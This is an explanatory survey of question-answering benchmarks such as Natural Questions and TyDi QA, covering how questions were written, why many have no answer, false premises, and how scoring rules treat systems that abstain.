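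In other ways, TyDi QA restricts its questions less. Its English questions average 7.1 words, so many would have fallen below the eight-word minimum of Natural Questions. About 10% are yes/no questions, compared with about 1% in Natural Questions. Its method also works in any language with willing writers and suitable text for prompts, while the filters for Natural Questions would have to be redesigned for each language.

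A writer's lack of interest does less harm than one might expect to a test of whether a system abstains when it should. Even a bored writer who asks for a postal code doesn't know whether the article will contain it, so they can't tailor the question to what the article leaves out.

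## Why does it matter that the question comes before the passage?

Someone who writes a question before seeing the article can't copy its wording. People who write a question while looking at its answer tend to reuse the words and grammar they see, an effect psychologists call priming. A system can then find the answer by picking the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question, without understanding either.

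*What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes a SQuAD question that begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". A reader can skip the rest of the question, search the paragraph for those two countries and answer with the third one listed beside them, Australia. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also observe that SQuAD's writers often borrowed part of the paragraph for their questions. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into SQuAD paragraphs. The correct answers stayed the same, but the added sentences easily fooled systems trained on SQuAD.

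Priming can also teach a system a misleading rule for abstaining. If answered questions usually repeat words from their passage, a system can learn to return NULL whenever the two share few words. That rule should work badly on Natural Questions and TyDi QA, because an article may answer a question in different words, and an article without the answer usually still names the question's subject, since a search engine chose it.

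### How many words a question shares with its answer

Clark and colleagues measured lexical overlap by counting the words each question shares with a 200-character window around its answer. They ignored the 100 most frequent words, which carry little meaning. For comparison, they used MLQA and XQuAD, the two datasets of translated SQuAD-style questions.

| Average words in common | English | Arabic | Russian |
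|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | (none) |
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

In English, overlap is four times as high in XQuAD as in TyDi QA. Overlap is measured as a count, so longer questions tend to score higher. TyDi QA's English questions average 7.1 words, so if overlap grew in proportion to length, XQuAD's would have to average about 28 words to explain the difference. SQuAD's questions are usually much shorter than that.

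XQuAD's translators saw each question together with its passage, which Clark and colleagues say primed them to use similar words. Consistent with this, XQuAD's overlap in Arabic is 85% of its overlap in English, compared with 67% for MLQA, which pairs its translated questions with separate Arabic articles. Grammar also lowers overlap outside English. In one Russian question from TyDi QA, the names of Uranus and Earth have different endings from those in the passage, so an exact comparison doesn't match them. But XQuAD's Russian questions follow the same grammar, and their overlap is still seven times as high as TyDi QA's.

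All of these figures cover only questions with an answer, since there is nothing to put the window around when the label is NULL.

A question writer can also know too much without seeing the passage. Researchers now often use language models to write test queries, and these models have been trained on text about most subjects. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied 100 search topics for which crowdworkers had written queries after reading only a short description of what someone wanted to know, and gave the same descriptions to eight language models. One description concerned a friend's health after a trip to the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's query included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that most people would learn only from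 the search results.

The researchers automatically flagged concepts that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the description and from every human query. With an ordinary prompt, these made up 6.8% of the non-generic concepts in the models' queries. The share was 6.3% with a prompt to avoid unsupported concepts, and 8.0% when the models received excerpts from relevant documents. Human judges thought that only 45.5% of a sample of flagged concepts required research, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, hiding the documents from a model made little difference, presumably because it had already learned much of what they contained.

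### Training on SQuAD and testing on TyDi QA

If systems trained on SQuAD learn to match words, they should struggle with TyDi QA's questions. Clark and colleagues tested this with multilingual BERT, which was pretrained on text in many languages. They simplified the task by giving the system only the passage that contained the answer and removing all unanswerable questions. They also left out Thai and Japanese, because some existing software relies on spaces between words.

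The TyDi QA paper compares two versions of multilingual BERT, one fine-tuned on TyDi QA's questions in nine languages and the other on SQuAD's 100,000 English questions. Both versions answered TyDi QA's development questions. Averaged over the eight languages other than English, the version trained on TyDi QA scored 79.0 on word-level F1, and the version trained on SQuAD scored 56.4. The estimate for a human annotator was 90.9.

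This gap of 22.6 points exaggerates the effect of question style, because the SQuAD version had no training questions in any of those eight languages. English is a better comparison, with scores of 76.8 and 73.4. That gap of 3.4 points is too small to support Clark and colleagues' conclusion that SQuAD's style of question has "very limited value" for training a system to answer TyDi QA's. It does suggest that each SQuAD question helps less, since SQuAD has more than ten times as many English questions, but even this is uncertain because the TyDi QA version may also have benefited from its training in the other languages.

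### Searching all of Wikipedia

Word matching matters more when a system has to find the passage itself. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* compared two ways of searching about 13 million blocks of text from English Wikipedia. The first was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the question words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The second was a learned retriever, part of a system called ORQA. It uses BERT to turn the question *q* and each block *b* into lists of 128 numbers, *h_q* and *h_b*, and scores their match by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results:

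S(b, q) = h_q · h_b

The researchers trained the retriever by taking a sentence out of its surrounding text and having the system find that text among thousands of others. In one example, the sentence describes how zebras outrun predators without naming zebras, so matching the word "zebra" wouldn't help. The researchers left the sentence in place 10% of the time so that the retriever would also learn to use exact wording. On Natural Questions, always removing the sentence lowered the score by almost 10 points, and never removing it lowered the score by 6, to about the level of BM25.

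For the question "how many senators per state in the us", BM25 led the system to a passage about Georgia's constitution and the answer "56". ORQA found a passage stating that two senators represent each state. BM25 did better on "when was diary of a wimpy kid double down published", where the exact title mattered. ORQA returned an earlier book in the series.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) repeated the comparison with a stronger learned retriever, DPR, trained on questions paired with passages that answer them. For the first study, the table gives the percentage of questions that each full system answered correctly. For the second, it gives the percentage for which each retriever ranked a passage containing the answer in its top 20.

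| Dataset | What the question writer had | Correct answers: BM25 / ORQA | Answer in top 20: BM25 / DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Neither answer nor passage | 26.5 / 33.3 | 59.1 / 78.4 |
| WebQuestions | Neither | 17.7 / 36.4 | 55.0 / 73.2 |
| CuratedTrec | Neither | 21.3 / 30.1 | 70.9 / 79.8 |
| TriviaQA | Answer | 47.1 / 45.0 | 66.9 / 79.4 |
| SQuAD | Answer and passage | 33.2 / 20.2 | 68.8 / 63.2 |

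The first study attributed the pattern to whether the writer knew the answer. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, seemed to fit with SQuAD because BM25 did better on both, though only slightly on TriviaQA. However, DPR, another learned retriever, clearly beats BM25 on TriviaQA and loses to it only on SQuAD. Whether the writer saw the passage therefore probably matters more than whether they knew the answer.

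Another possible explanation for SQuAD's results is that its questions come from only 536 articles, so a retriever trained on them sees little of Wikipedia. This accounts for much of ORQA's 13-point deficit, which was only 1.6 points on development questions held out from the training data. But *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* reports a result that this can't explain. DPR trained on the four other datasets, and never on SQuAD, found answers to 51.6% of SQuAD's questions, 17 points fewer than BM25. The lack of training on SQuAD doesn't seem enough to explain this gap, since a version trained only on Natural Questions beat BM25 by about 15 points on both WebQuestions and CuratedTrec.

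*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) provides further evidence that SQuAD rewards word matching. It trained a retriever to imitate BM25 and combined it with an ordinary learned one. On SQuAD, the combination raised the share of questions with an answer in the top 100 passages by 13.6 percentage points over the best earlier learned retriever.

### Independent of the passage but not of the search engine

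In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, the article can't have influenced the question, because it was found afterwards by searching Google for that question. *PolQA* (2022), which describes a Polish question-answering dataset, explains how finding passages by search can reintroduce lexical overlap. A search method that depends on shared words will never return a passage that shares no words with the question, so the finished dataset may favour systems that match words. Google's search doesn't rely on shared words alone, which should weaken the effect, but annotators still saw only the page it had selected.

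The questions also depend partly on Wikipedia. Natural Questions keeps only queries that lead to a Wikipedia page. TyDi QA's question writers saw the openings of Wikipedia articles as prompts and usually repeated the name of the article's subject. That name helps a search engine find the right article, but it is much less useful for finding the answer within that article, which may mention its subject in every paragraph.

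Search engines also influence what people ask. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, note that people rarely type complex questions into a search engine because they don't expect it to handle them. They also warn that Google queries are not a representative sample of the questions a person asks in a day. The wording of a question doesn't always reveal why someone asked it. For example, SQuAD includes "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", which a college applicant could have typed into Google.

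### Questions with more than one answer

People who don't know an answer often don't know what they need to specify. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", which could be about sugar's chemical formula or the plants it comes from. Someone who had just read a passage about sugar cane would probably have asked something more precise.

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) measured how common such ambiguity is in Natural Questions. They took 14,042 questions with short answers, set aside the original articles and had crowdworkers search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When workers found several, they rewrote the question so that each version had only one. Workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions. The training figure is lower, probably because only one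 worker looked at each question.

Many of these ambiguities are hard to notice without research. The question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and opened in cinemas on November 16. Another person asked in which season Meredith and Derek get married in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

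The count includes distinctions that many questioners wouldn't care about. For example, most people who ask when a film came out want its cinema release date. The count also covers only questions that the original annotators had judged good and found a short answer to, so it isn't an estimate for the whole dataset. But it shows that those annotators couldn't have caught most of the ambiguity when they judged each question without seeing the page.

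Ambiguity also makes some answerability labels depend on which page the search returns. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger discuss the query "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics". Natural Questions gives the answers 1960 and 1980 because Google returned a page about the men's ice hockey team. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018. If Google had returned a page about that team, one annotator might have marked those years, while another might have assumed the question was about the men and marked NULL.

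A system could instead ask the person what they meant. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question. Deciding when to ask is still a research problem. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes obviously incomplete questions, like "Who won?", from those that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as ambiguous. The Harry Potter question is of the second kind.

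### The case for trivia questions

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger see this ambiguity as a reason to learn from trivia tournaments, whose question writers work hard to rule out unintended answers. They compare a benchmark to a tournament because both are meant to show which competitor is better. A question helps rank systems only if some get it right and others get it wrong. Every system should abstain on "asdf", and every system will probably fail on "what is the oldest north-facing kosher restaurant", so neither question helps.

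Wrong labels also make questions less useful for comparing systems, especially if many of the mislabelled questions are ones that would otherwise separate the best systems. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many questions it takes to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. In the case they highlight, 2,500 are enough if every question is useful, but 15,000 are needed if three quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly labelled. The Natural Questions test set has 7,842 questions, so by this standard, how well it can rank similar systems depends heavily on how many of its questions are useful.

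Their preferred format is Quizbowl, a competition where a moderator reads a long question that begins with obscure clues and ends with easy ones. Players can interrupt at any point, but lose points if they are wrong, so one question can distinguish several levels of knowledge by how early each player answers correctly. Some object that such questions are artificial because the writer knows the answer, but the researchers reply that the same is true of a final exam.

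Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* describes the disagreement as one between two research traditions. The Cranfield tradition aims to serve users and is named after the British university where researchers developed standard tests for library indexes. The Manchester tradition, named partly after Alan Turing's university, aims to test intelligence. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber argue that Manchester-style contests need far fewer questions. They cite the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where 122 answers convinced the public that IBM's Watson was better than two champions. But a test that small can reliably detect only a large difference, and the earlier simulation required 2,500 questions even under ideal conditions.

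They don't defend SQuAD, even though its writers also knew the answers. They blame its shortcuts on priming and on crowdworkers who wrote each question as quickly as possible. Trivia writers, by contrast, often take pride in writing good questions.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, by contrast, consider Natural Questions a better benchmark because a system that solved it would be useful to people. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber concede that expert trivia questions are unlikely to change how a smart assistant answers its users. They also suggest that Watson's commercial difficulties after *Jeopardy!* may have come from the move from winning a contest to serving customers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that practical systems must cope with unclear questions, but they want benchmarks to treat ambiguity as part of the task instead of rewarding systems that happen to share the annotators' assumptions.

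Carefully edited questions and questions from people seeking information are each better for a different purpose. Edited questions are better for ranking systems by what they know, because vague wording and faulty labels affect fewer of the results. Quizbowl even tests something close to abstaining, since a player must judge whether the clues so far are enough to answer. But every Quizbowl question has an answer, and a player who waits will hear easier clues. Someone searching for an answer to their own question has no such assurance, so a system that reads the page they find must be able to recognise when the answer isn't there.

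## Why do these questions have no answer?

The label NULL doesn't record why a question went unanswered. To find out why, Asai and Choi searched the web for answers to 800 unanswerable questions. They took 450 from the development data of Natural Questions and 350, in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu, from that of TyDi QA. All the original annotators, five per question in Natural Questions and three in TyDi QA, had agreed that these questions had no answer.

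Asai and Choi themselves examined the English questions. On a first set of 100, they agreed on why the question had no answer for roughly 70%. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on more than 90% of new samples. For TyDi QA, they recruited five native speakers, who searched in both English and the question's language.

### Six causes

Three of the causes are kinds of retrieval miss, in which a valid question comes with an article that doesn't answer it in a single passage.

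A factoid miss is a question with a short factual answer that the article lacks. One TyDi QA question asks in Japanese how old Vincent Thomas Lombardi, an American football coach, was when he died. Google returned the article on Toshiyuki Morikawa, a voice actor who has played a character named Vincent. Japanese Wikipedia's article on Lombardi gives the answer, 57.

Some non-factoid questions have no answer because they need an explanation, usually longer than a sentence, that no single paragraph gives in full. For example, "What is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog" was paired with the article on the Bernese mountain dog, where no single paragraph compares the two breeds.

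In a multi-evidence miss, answering the question requires facts from two or more paragraphs or articles. One Korean question was which series of *Doctor Who* had the highest ratings, which requires comparing the figures for every series. This question was also paired with the wrong page, because Google returned the article on *Code Blue*, a Japanese medical drama.

The other three causes are faults in the question or its label. An invalid question is too vague, ambiguous or subjective to have a definite answer. For example, "the judds love can build a bridge album" names a country music duo and one of their albums but doesn't specify what the user wants to know. A question with a false premise assumes something untrue. The query about the Harry Potter film of 2008 does this, since the sixth film was due that year but was delayed until 2009. A missed answer is in the article, but every annotator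 overlooked it. For example, all five annotators marked the question of who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* as NULL, although the article on the film names Vivica A. Fox.

| Cause | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, all five | Bengali | Japanese | Korean | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid miss | 25% | 61% | 68% | 61% | 57% | 50% | 74% |
| Non-factoid miss | 20% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
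| Multi-evidence miss | 6% | 15% | 4% | 15% | 20% | 32% | 0% |
| Invalid question | 38% | 8% | 4% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| False premise | 3% | 2% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missed answer | 8% | 7% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 4% | 12% |

The Bengali, Russian and Telugu figures come from only 50 questions each, so one question changes them by two percentage points. (The published Telugu figures add up to 102%.)

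Invalid questions are the largest group in Natural Questions but a small one in TyDi QA, as expected from the instructions TyDi QA's writers received. The 38% is also higher than the 27% of NULL labels in the Natural Questions training data that came from annotators rejecting the question. Requiring unanimity probably explains part of the difference, because five people will readily agree that a fragment has no answer but may disagree about whether a paragraph answers a clear question.

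Requiring unanimity should also make missed answers rarer, because an answer is missed only if every annotator overlooks it. When linguists checked TyDi QA's Finnish and Russian labels, 15% of the NULLs were wrong, compared with 4% of the Russian questions here. The share of missed answers is therefore probably higher in the training data, where each question has one annotator, than in this table. For Natural Questions, Kim and colleagues examined 100 other questions that five annotators had unanimously marked NULL, and also found that 8% had an answer on the page.

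### Where the missing answers were

For factoid misses, Asai and Choi recorded where they or the native speakers eventually found the answer.

| | Table or infobox in the same article | Another Wikipedia article | Elsewhere on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3 | 26 | 90 |
| Bengali | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| Japanese | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Korean | 13 | 30 | 11 |
| Russian | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Telugu | 4 | 5 | 14 |

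In Natural Questions, 76% of the missing answers were outside Wikipedia. In TyDi QA, 55% were in a different Wikipedia article in the pooled sample, which suggests that Google chose the wrong article more often than it did for Natural Questions. For example, a Russian question about how many stamps the Soviet Union issued in 1938 was paired with the general article on Soviet stamps, although a separate article on that year's stamps gives the answer, 97. Another 23% of TyDi QA's missing answers were in tables and infoboxes that its researchers had removed from the articles.

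The other websites ranged from fan pages to shops. A fan site for the anime series *Fairy Tail* gave the release date of episode 278. For the query "around the world in 80 days book pages", Asai and Choi accepted 130 pages, the length of a 2018 paperback listed on Amazon. Other editions have different lengths, so this query arguably has no single answer either.

The native speakers searched but couldn't find answers to some questions, such as who the father of the Bangladeshi scientist Abdus Sattar Khan was, or what the main crop is in the Indian village of Onuru. Asai and Choi also list "how many blocks does hassan whiteside have in his career" as a question without a source. Whiteside is a professional basketball player, and sports statistics sites normally publish such totals, so even a search of the whole web can miss an answer.

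Most of these questions are therefore unanswerable only if the answer must come from the page they were paired with. In TyDi QA, retrieval misses and missed answers make up 90% of the sample, and nearly all of those questions presumably have an answer somewhere. In Natural Questions, these two categories make up 59%, and the other 41% are invalid questions and false premises. Asai and Choi found that small edits would fix many of the ambiguous or badly formed queries, and they suggest that future annotators make those edits or ask the person what they meant.

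A better search engine wouldn't be enough to answer all the valid questions. Non-factoid questions and questions that need several pieces of evidence make up 26% of the Natural Questions sample and 22% of the TyDi QA sample. For example, the Korean question "How did utilitarianism affect the UK?" needs an answer written from several passages, which neither dataset allows.

### Which causes a system can recognise

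The wording of some questions suggests that they have no answer. Asai and Choi measured how much the wording reveals by training a question-only model, a classifier that predicts answerability from the question alone. They trained it on questions labelled as having a short answer, only a long answer, or no answer. On Natural Questions, it correctly predicted whether there was an answer 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "answerable".

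The table compares the question-only model with ETC (Extended Transformer Construction), a Google model for long documents that reads the article as well as the question. It gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model wrongly treated as answerable. The last column gives the question-only model's errors on TyDi QA.

| Cause | Natural Questions in sample | Question-only errors | ETC errors | Question-only errors, TyDi QA |
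|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid miss | 112 | 34% | 24% | 21% |
| Non-factoid miss | 87 | 17% | 23% | 17% |
| Multi-evidence miss | 29 | 28% | 19% | 17% |
| Invalid question | 165 | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| False premise | 14 | 43% | 14% | 14% |
| Missed answer | 35 | 47% | 49% | 32% |

On average across all these questions from Natural Questions, the question-only model was wrong about 22% of the time and ETC about 19%. Reading the article helped surprisingly little on this sample, partly because both models did so well on invalid questions. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions that both models had classified correctly. About a third were obviously vague or weren't proper questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Others contained a telltale phrase, like "which of the following would result in an snp?", which someone had apparently copied from a multiple-choice test without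 the choices. About one in seven asked for a list or a superlative, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which a single paragraph rarely provides.

A factoid miss usually offers no such clue, because nothing is wrong with the question. The system has to detect that the article lacks one particular fact, and ETC improved most clearly on the question-only model here. But an article about a similar subject can also mislead it, as the one on Billy Joel's "My Life" did with the query "who sang the song angel of my life". The article's title lacks only the words "angel of", but they make it a different song. A system that adds up matching words will score this as a close match. To abstain, it must treat the title as a single name that has to match completely.

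Non-factoid misses may show the same weakness, since ETC made more errors on them than the question-only model did. An article on Bernese mountain dogs contains many sentences that seem relevant to a comparison of dog breeds. The difference between the models is only about five questions, though, so it could be due to chance.

In some of the cases with missed answers, ETC found the correct answer and lost credit because all five annotators had overlooked it, so its high error rate there isn't really a failure to abstain. Questions with missed answers make up 8% of the sample but about a fifth of ETC's recorded errors. Without them, its error rate would fall from 19% to about 16%.

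### Unverified and false premises

Only 3% of the questions that Asai and Choi took from Natural Questions had a false premise. Kim and colleagues reported a much higher figure for a related problem involving presuppositions, the assumptions that a speaker takes for granted. For example, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that some linguist invented it. In January 2021, Google answered "Thomas Edison" without correcting the mistake, though Edison was not a linguist.

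Two researchers on Kim's team examined 100 unanswerable questions that began with words like "who", "what" or "when". They agreed that 30 of these had a presupposition that couldn't be verified from the article. Questions that begin with such words make up about 69% of the development data, so Kim and colleagues estimated that unverifiable presuppositions explain about 21% of all unanswerable questions.

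The gap between 21% and 3% comes mostly from the difference between a presupposition that can't be verified from the page and one that is false. The query "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" presupposes that a DVD release exists. If the article never mentions one, the presupposition is unverifiable, but it isn't false, since Asai and Choi found the release date elsewhere. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) counts only presuppositions that are false in the world, and finds them in fewer than 5% of all questions in Natural Questions. It suggests that the dataset's heavy filtering removed others.

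False premises are more common where people ask about things they don't understand. CREPE contains about 8,400 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and about a quarter of them have a false presupposition. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. Another asked how any action can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, without realising that the two forces act on different objects. Annotators used the most upvoted reply to decide whether a premise was false. Xu and colleagues had counted 10% on the same forum, because they excluded questions whose replies rejected the premise only in part.

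Experts make such mistakes too. Yu and colleagues looked at 48 unanswerable questions that specialists in language processing had asked about research papers, and found false presuppositions in a quarter of them. One specialist asked why a paper hadn't tried transformers, although it had used BERT, which is a type of transformer network.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. They also discarded questions they couldn't judge without special expertise, which may be the ones where mistaken assumptions are most common. Their paper compares the 13% with Kim and colleagues' 21%, but the 21% covers only unanswerable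 questions and counts unverifiable premises as well as false ones.

### The difficulty of checking premises

Deciding whether a premise is false is hard even for people. On CREPE, Yu and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for questions with and without false premises. People who searched the web scored 71, compared with 85 for people who could read the most upvoted reply. A model given only the question scored 67, and a system that also retrieved Wikipedia passages did no better. When that system overlooked a false premise, it had usually failed to retrieve the right evidence.

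*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 CREPE questions, half of them with false premises. It scored each warning signal by how often the signal ranked a random false-premise question as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing would score 0.50. The models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, so they answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations scored between 0.69 and 0.78, which suggests that the models encode some relevant information that doesn't show in their answers.

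Larger models detect more false premises but often answer the question anyway. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 real questions from a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors for advice. In each case, the doctor had corrected an assumption instead of simply answering. On 100 of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption 88% of the time, but 73% of its responses still gave the advice requested, so at least 61% did both. In one of the paper's illustrations, a diabetic woman with a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter. The model warns her that she may need urgent care and then explains how to look for the splinter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave the requested advice in 60% of cases, and in 33% even when given a list of the false assumptions.

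In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on questions they had constructed. They found that models that reason step by step were slightly more accurate than others, by 2% to 11%, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false presuppositions.

A system can catch more false premises by being more suspicious, but it will then reject more sound questions. Wang and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5. For a question with a false premise, 5 means that the response clearly corrects it. For a sound question, 5 means that the response doesn't challenge it, whether or not the answer is right. If *P* is the share of questions with false premises, and *V_F* and *V_T* are the average scores on questions with false and true premises, then the expected score is

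*P* × *V_F* + (1 − *P*) × *V_T*

The next table applies this formula to their results on CREPE for Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, with *P* set to 0.13.

| Method | False premise | Sound premise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.80 | 4.91 | 4.64 |
| First decide whether the question has a false premise | 3.38 | 1.12 | 1.41 |

With the second method, the model challenged nearly every sound question. On these figures, checking first would be better only if more than about 87% of questions had false premises. This is an extreme case, but Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across almost all the models and methods they tested, and answering directly had the best expected score.

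Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions in a set of questions about cancer, but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The failure to accept true presuppositions has been attributed to fact-checking that rejects whatever it can't prove.

Kim and colleagues proposed responses that say a premise could not be verified, rather than that it is false. If asked when the fourth *Back to the Future* film comes out, a system would reply that it could not verify that the film ever will. They tested this kind of reply on five people, using 100 questions with presuppositions that couldn't be verified from the article. The participants preferred it both to a plain statement that the question was unanswerable and to the output of a system that could search all of Wikipedia. That system had responded to the question about buying a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel with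 a sentence about a stolen garden gnome. The researchers wrote the replies by hand, so the study shows what people would like a system to say if it could reliably identify the unverified premise. When they gave ETC automatically generated presuppositions and automatic judgements of whether the article supported them, its accuracy at predicting answerability rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%.

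## How is a system scored when it may decline to answer?

To score a system that may abstain, researchers need to know which questions it should have answered. Annotators often disagree about this, even after reading the same page. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this disagreement in Natural Questions and based their scoring rule on the results.

### Where annotators disagree

Four of the researchers, who had also written the annotators' guidelines, judged 139 examples for which an annotator had marked a long answer. They judged each answer separately, then met to agree on a verdict. They called an answer correct if it was clearly so beyond reasonable doubt, and wrong if they saw no convincing evidence for it. A middle category was for answers that would satisfy one reasonable person but leave another with reasonable doubts. They judged a sample of short answers in the same way.

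| Verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

The Natural Questions researchers count debatable answers as correct, which gives a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. They also think an annotator could justifiably return NULL in a debatable case.

Another 24 people then annotated each example, for a total of 25 annotations per example. The original answer was nearly always correct in the four experts' judgment when more than 80% of the annotators had marked some long answer, and usually wrong when fewer than 20% had. Between 20% and 80%, most of the disagreement was over debatable answers.

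Defensible and wrong answers are most clearly separated by whether at least 40% of the annotators had marked an answer. In the 122 examples that met this threshold, the experts judged 114 of the original answers correct or debatable. For the other 17, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the share of wrong answers as "over 35% (11/17)", but 11 out of 17 is 65%. About 14 of all 139 answers (10%) were wrong, and 8 of those were in the larger group, so the right figure is probably 6 out of 17, or 35%. If so, most of the answers in the smaller group were defensible, even though most annotators had returned NULL.

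One of the questions was "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Of the 25 annotators, 6 marked "to the lungs" as the short answer, 4 marked "the lungs" and 4 marked "lungs". Another 6 thought these answers too vague and chose something more precise, such as a phrase naming the valve and the arteries the blood passes through. The remaining 5 decided the page had no adequate short answer. The annotators all read the page correctly but disagreed about how much detail the questioner wanted, which the query doesn't specify.

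Annotators can also agree that there is an answer but mark it in different places. For "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb", they marked seven different passages about tungsten. Such wide disagreement is unusual for long answers, where the most popular choice for each question accounts for 83% of the answers marked, and the two most popular for 96%. For short answers, the most popular choice accounts for 64%.

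### Two answers out of five

Each development and test question in Natural Questions has labels from five annotators. If at least two of them marked a long answer, the system must return one that at least one annotator chose to be correct. If fewer than two did, it must return NULL. The threshold of two in five is 40%, and nearly all the answers in the study that more than 40% of annotators chose were defensible.

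Let *a* be the five labels, *n(a)* the number of them that aren't NULL, and *l* the system's output. The function *h* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't:

- *h(a, l)* = 1 if *n(a)* ≥ 2 and *l* is one of the answers in *a*
- *h(a, l)* = 1 if *n(a)* < 2 and *l* is NULL
- *h(a, l)* = 0 in every other case

Accuracy is the average of *h* over all questions, but the main scores are precision, recall and F1. For these, an answer is correct if *h* is 1, and a question counts as answerable if *n(a)* ≥ 2.

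Here is how the rule applies to two invented questions.

| | Labels from five annotators | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | Paragraph 3, paragraph 3, paragraph 7, NULL, NULL | Paragraph 3 or 7 |
| Question B | Paragraph 2, NULL, NULL, NULL, NULL | NULL |

Suppose a system returns paragraph 7 for question A and paragraph 2 for question B, each chosen by only one annotator. The first output is correct, but the second is wrong because the correct output for question B is NULL. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1 and F1 is 0.67. A system that returns NULL for both questions has the same accuracy, 50%, but its F1 is 0 because it has given no correct answers.

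Recall depends only on the questions that require an answer, so wrong answers to the other questions can't lower it. *Answer Span Correction in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used this to measure a system's performance on the answerable test questions, whose labels Google keeps secret. The paper reports the recall that the leaderboard gave a version of the system that always answers.

The same rule applies to short answers, but it is harsher there because the wording must match exactly. If five annotators are drawn at random from the 25 who labelled the question about the right ventricle, there is a 62% chance that at least one marked exactly "lungs" and a 78% chance that at least one marked exactly "to the lungs". A system that gives either answer will often lose credit for a difference in wording that wouldn't matter to the person asking.

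### When should a system answer?

A system trained on many individual labels can learn roughly how likely an annotator is to find an answer. Let *g* be this probability for a particular question and page, and suppose that all the annotators who find an answer choose the same one. NULL is then the correct output if none of the five annotators gives an answer or if exactly one does:

P(NULL is correct) = (1 − *g*)⁵ + 5*g*(1 − *g*)⁴

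The first term is the probability that all five annotators return NULL. The second is the probability that one particular annotator answers and the other four don't, multiplied by five because it could be any of them. To be right as often as possible, the system should answer when this sum is below one half, which happens when *g* is above about 0.314.

| *g* | Probability that an answer is required |
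|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.314 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |

For example, at *g* = 0.4 the sum is 0.078 + 0.259, or about 0.34, which leaves a 66% chance that an answer is required. The system should therefore answer, even though an estimated 60% of annotators would return NULL.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues derive this rule for accuracy, but the leaderboard ranks systems by F1, which favours answering even more often. F1 can be rewritten as

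F1 = 2 × correct answers / (answers given + questions that require an answer)

Giving one more answer, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.75 gains by giving any answer that is more than 37.5% likely to be correct, including many that are probably wrong. This threshold is right for someone who gains 1 point from a correct answer and loses 0.6 points from a wrong one. Anyone who considers a wrong answer worse than that needs a more cautious system than the one with the best F1.

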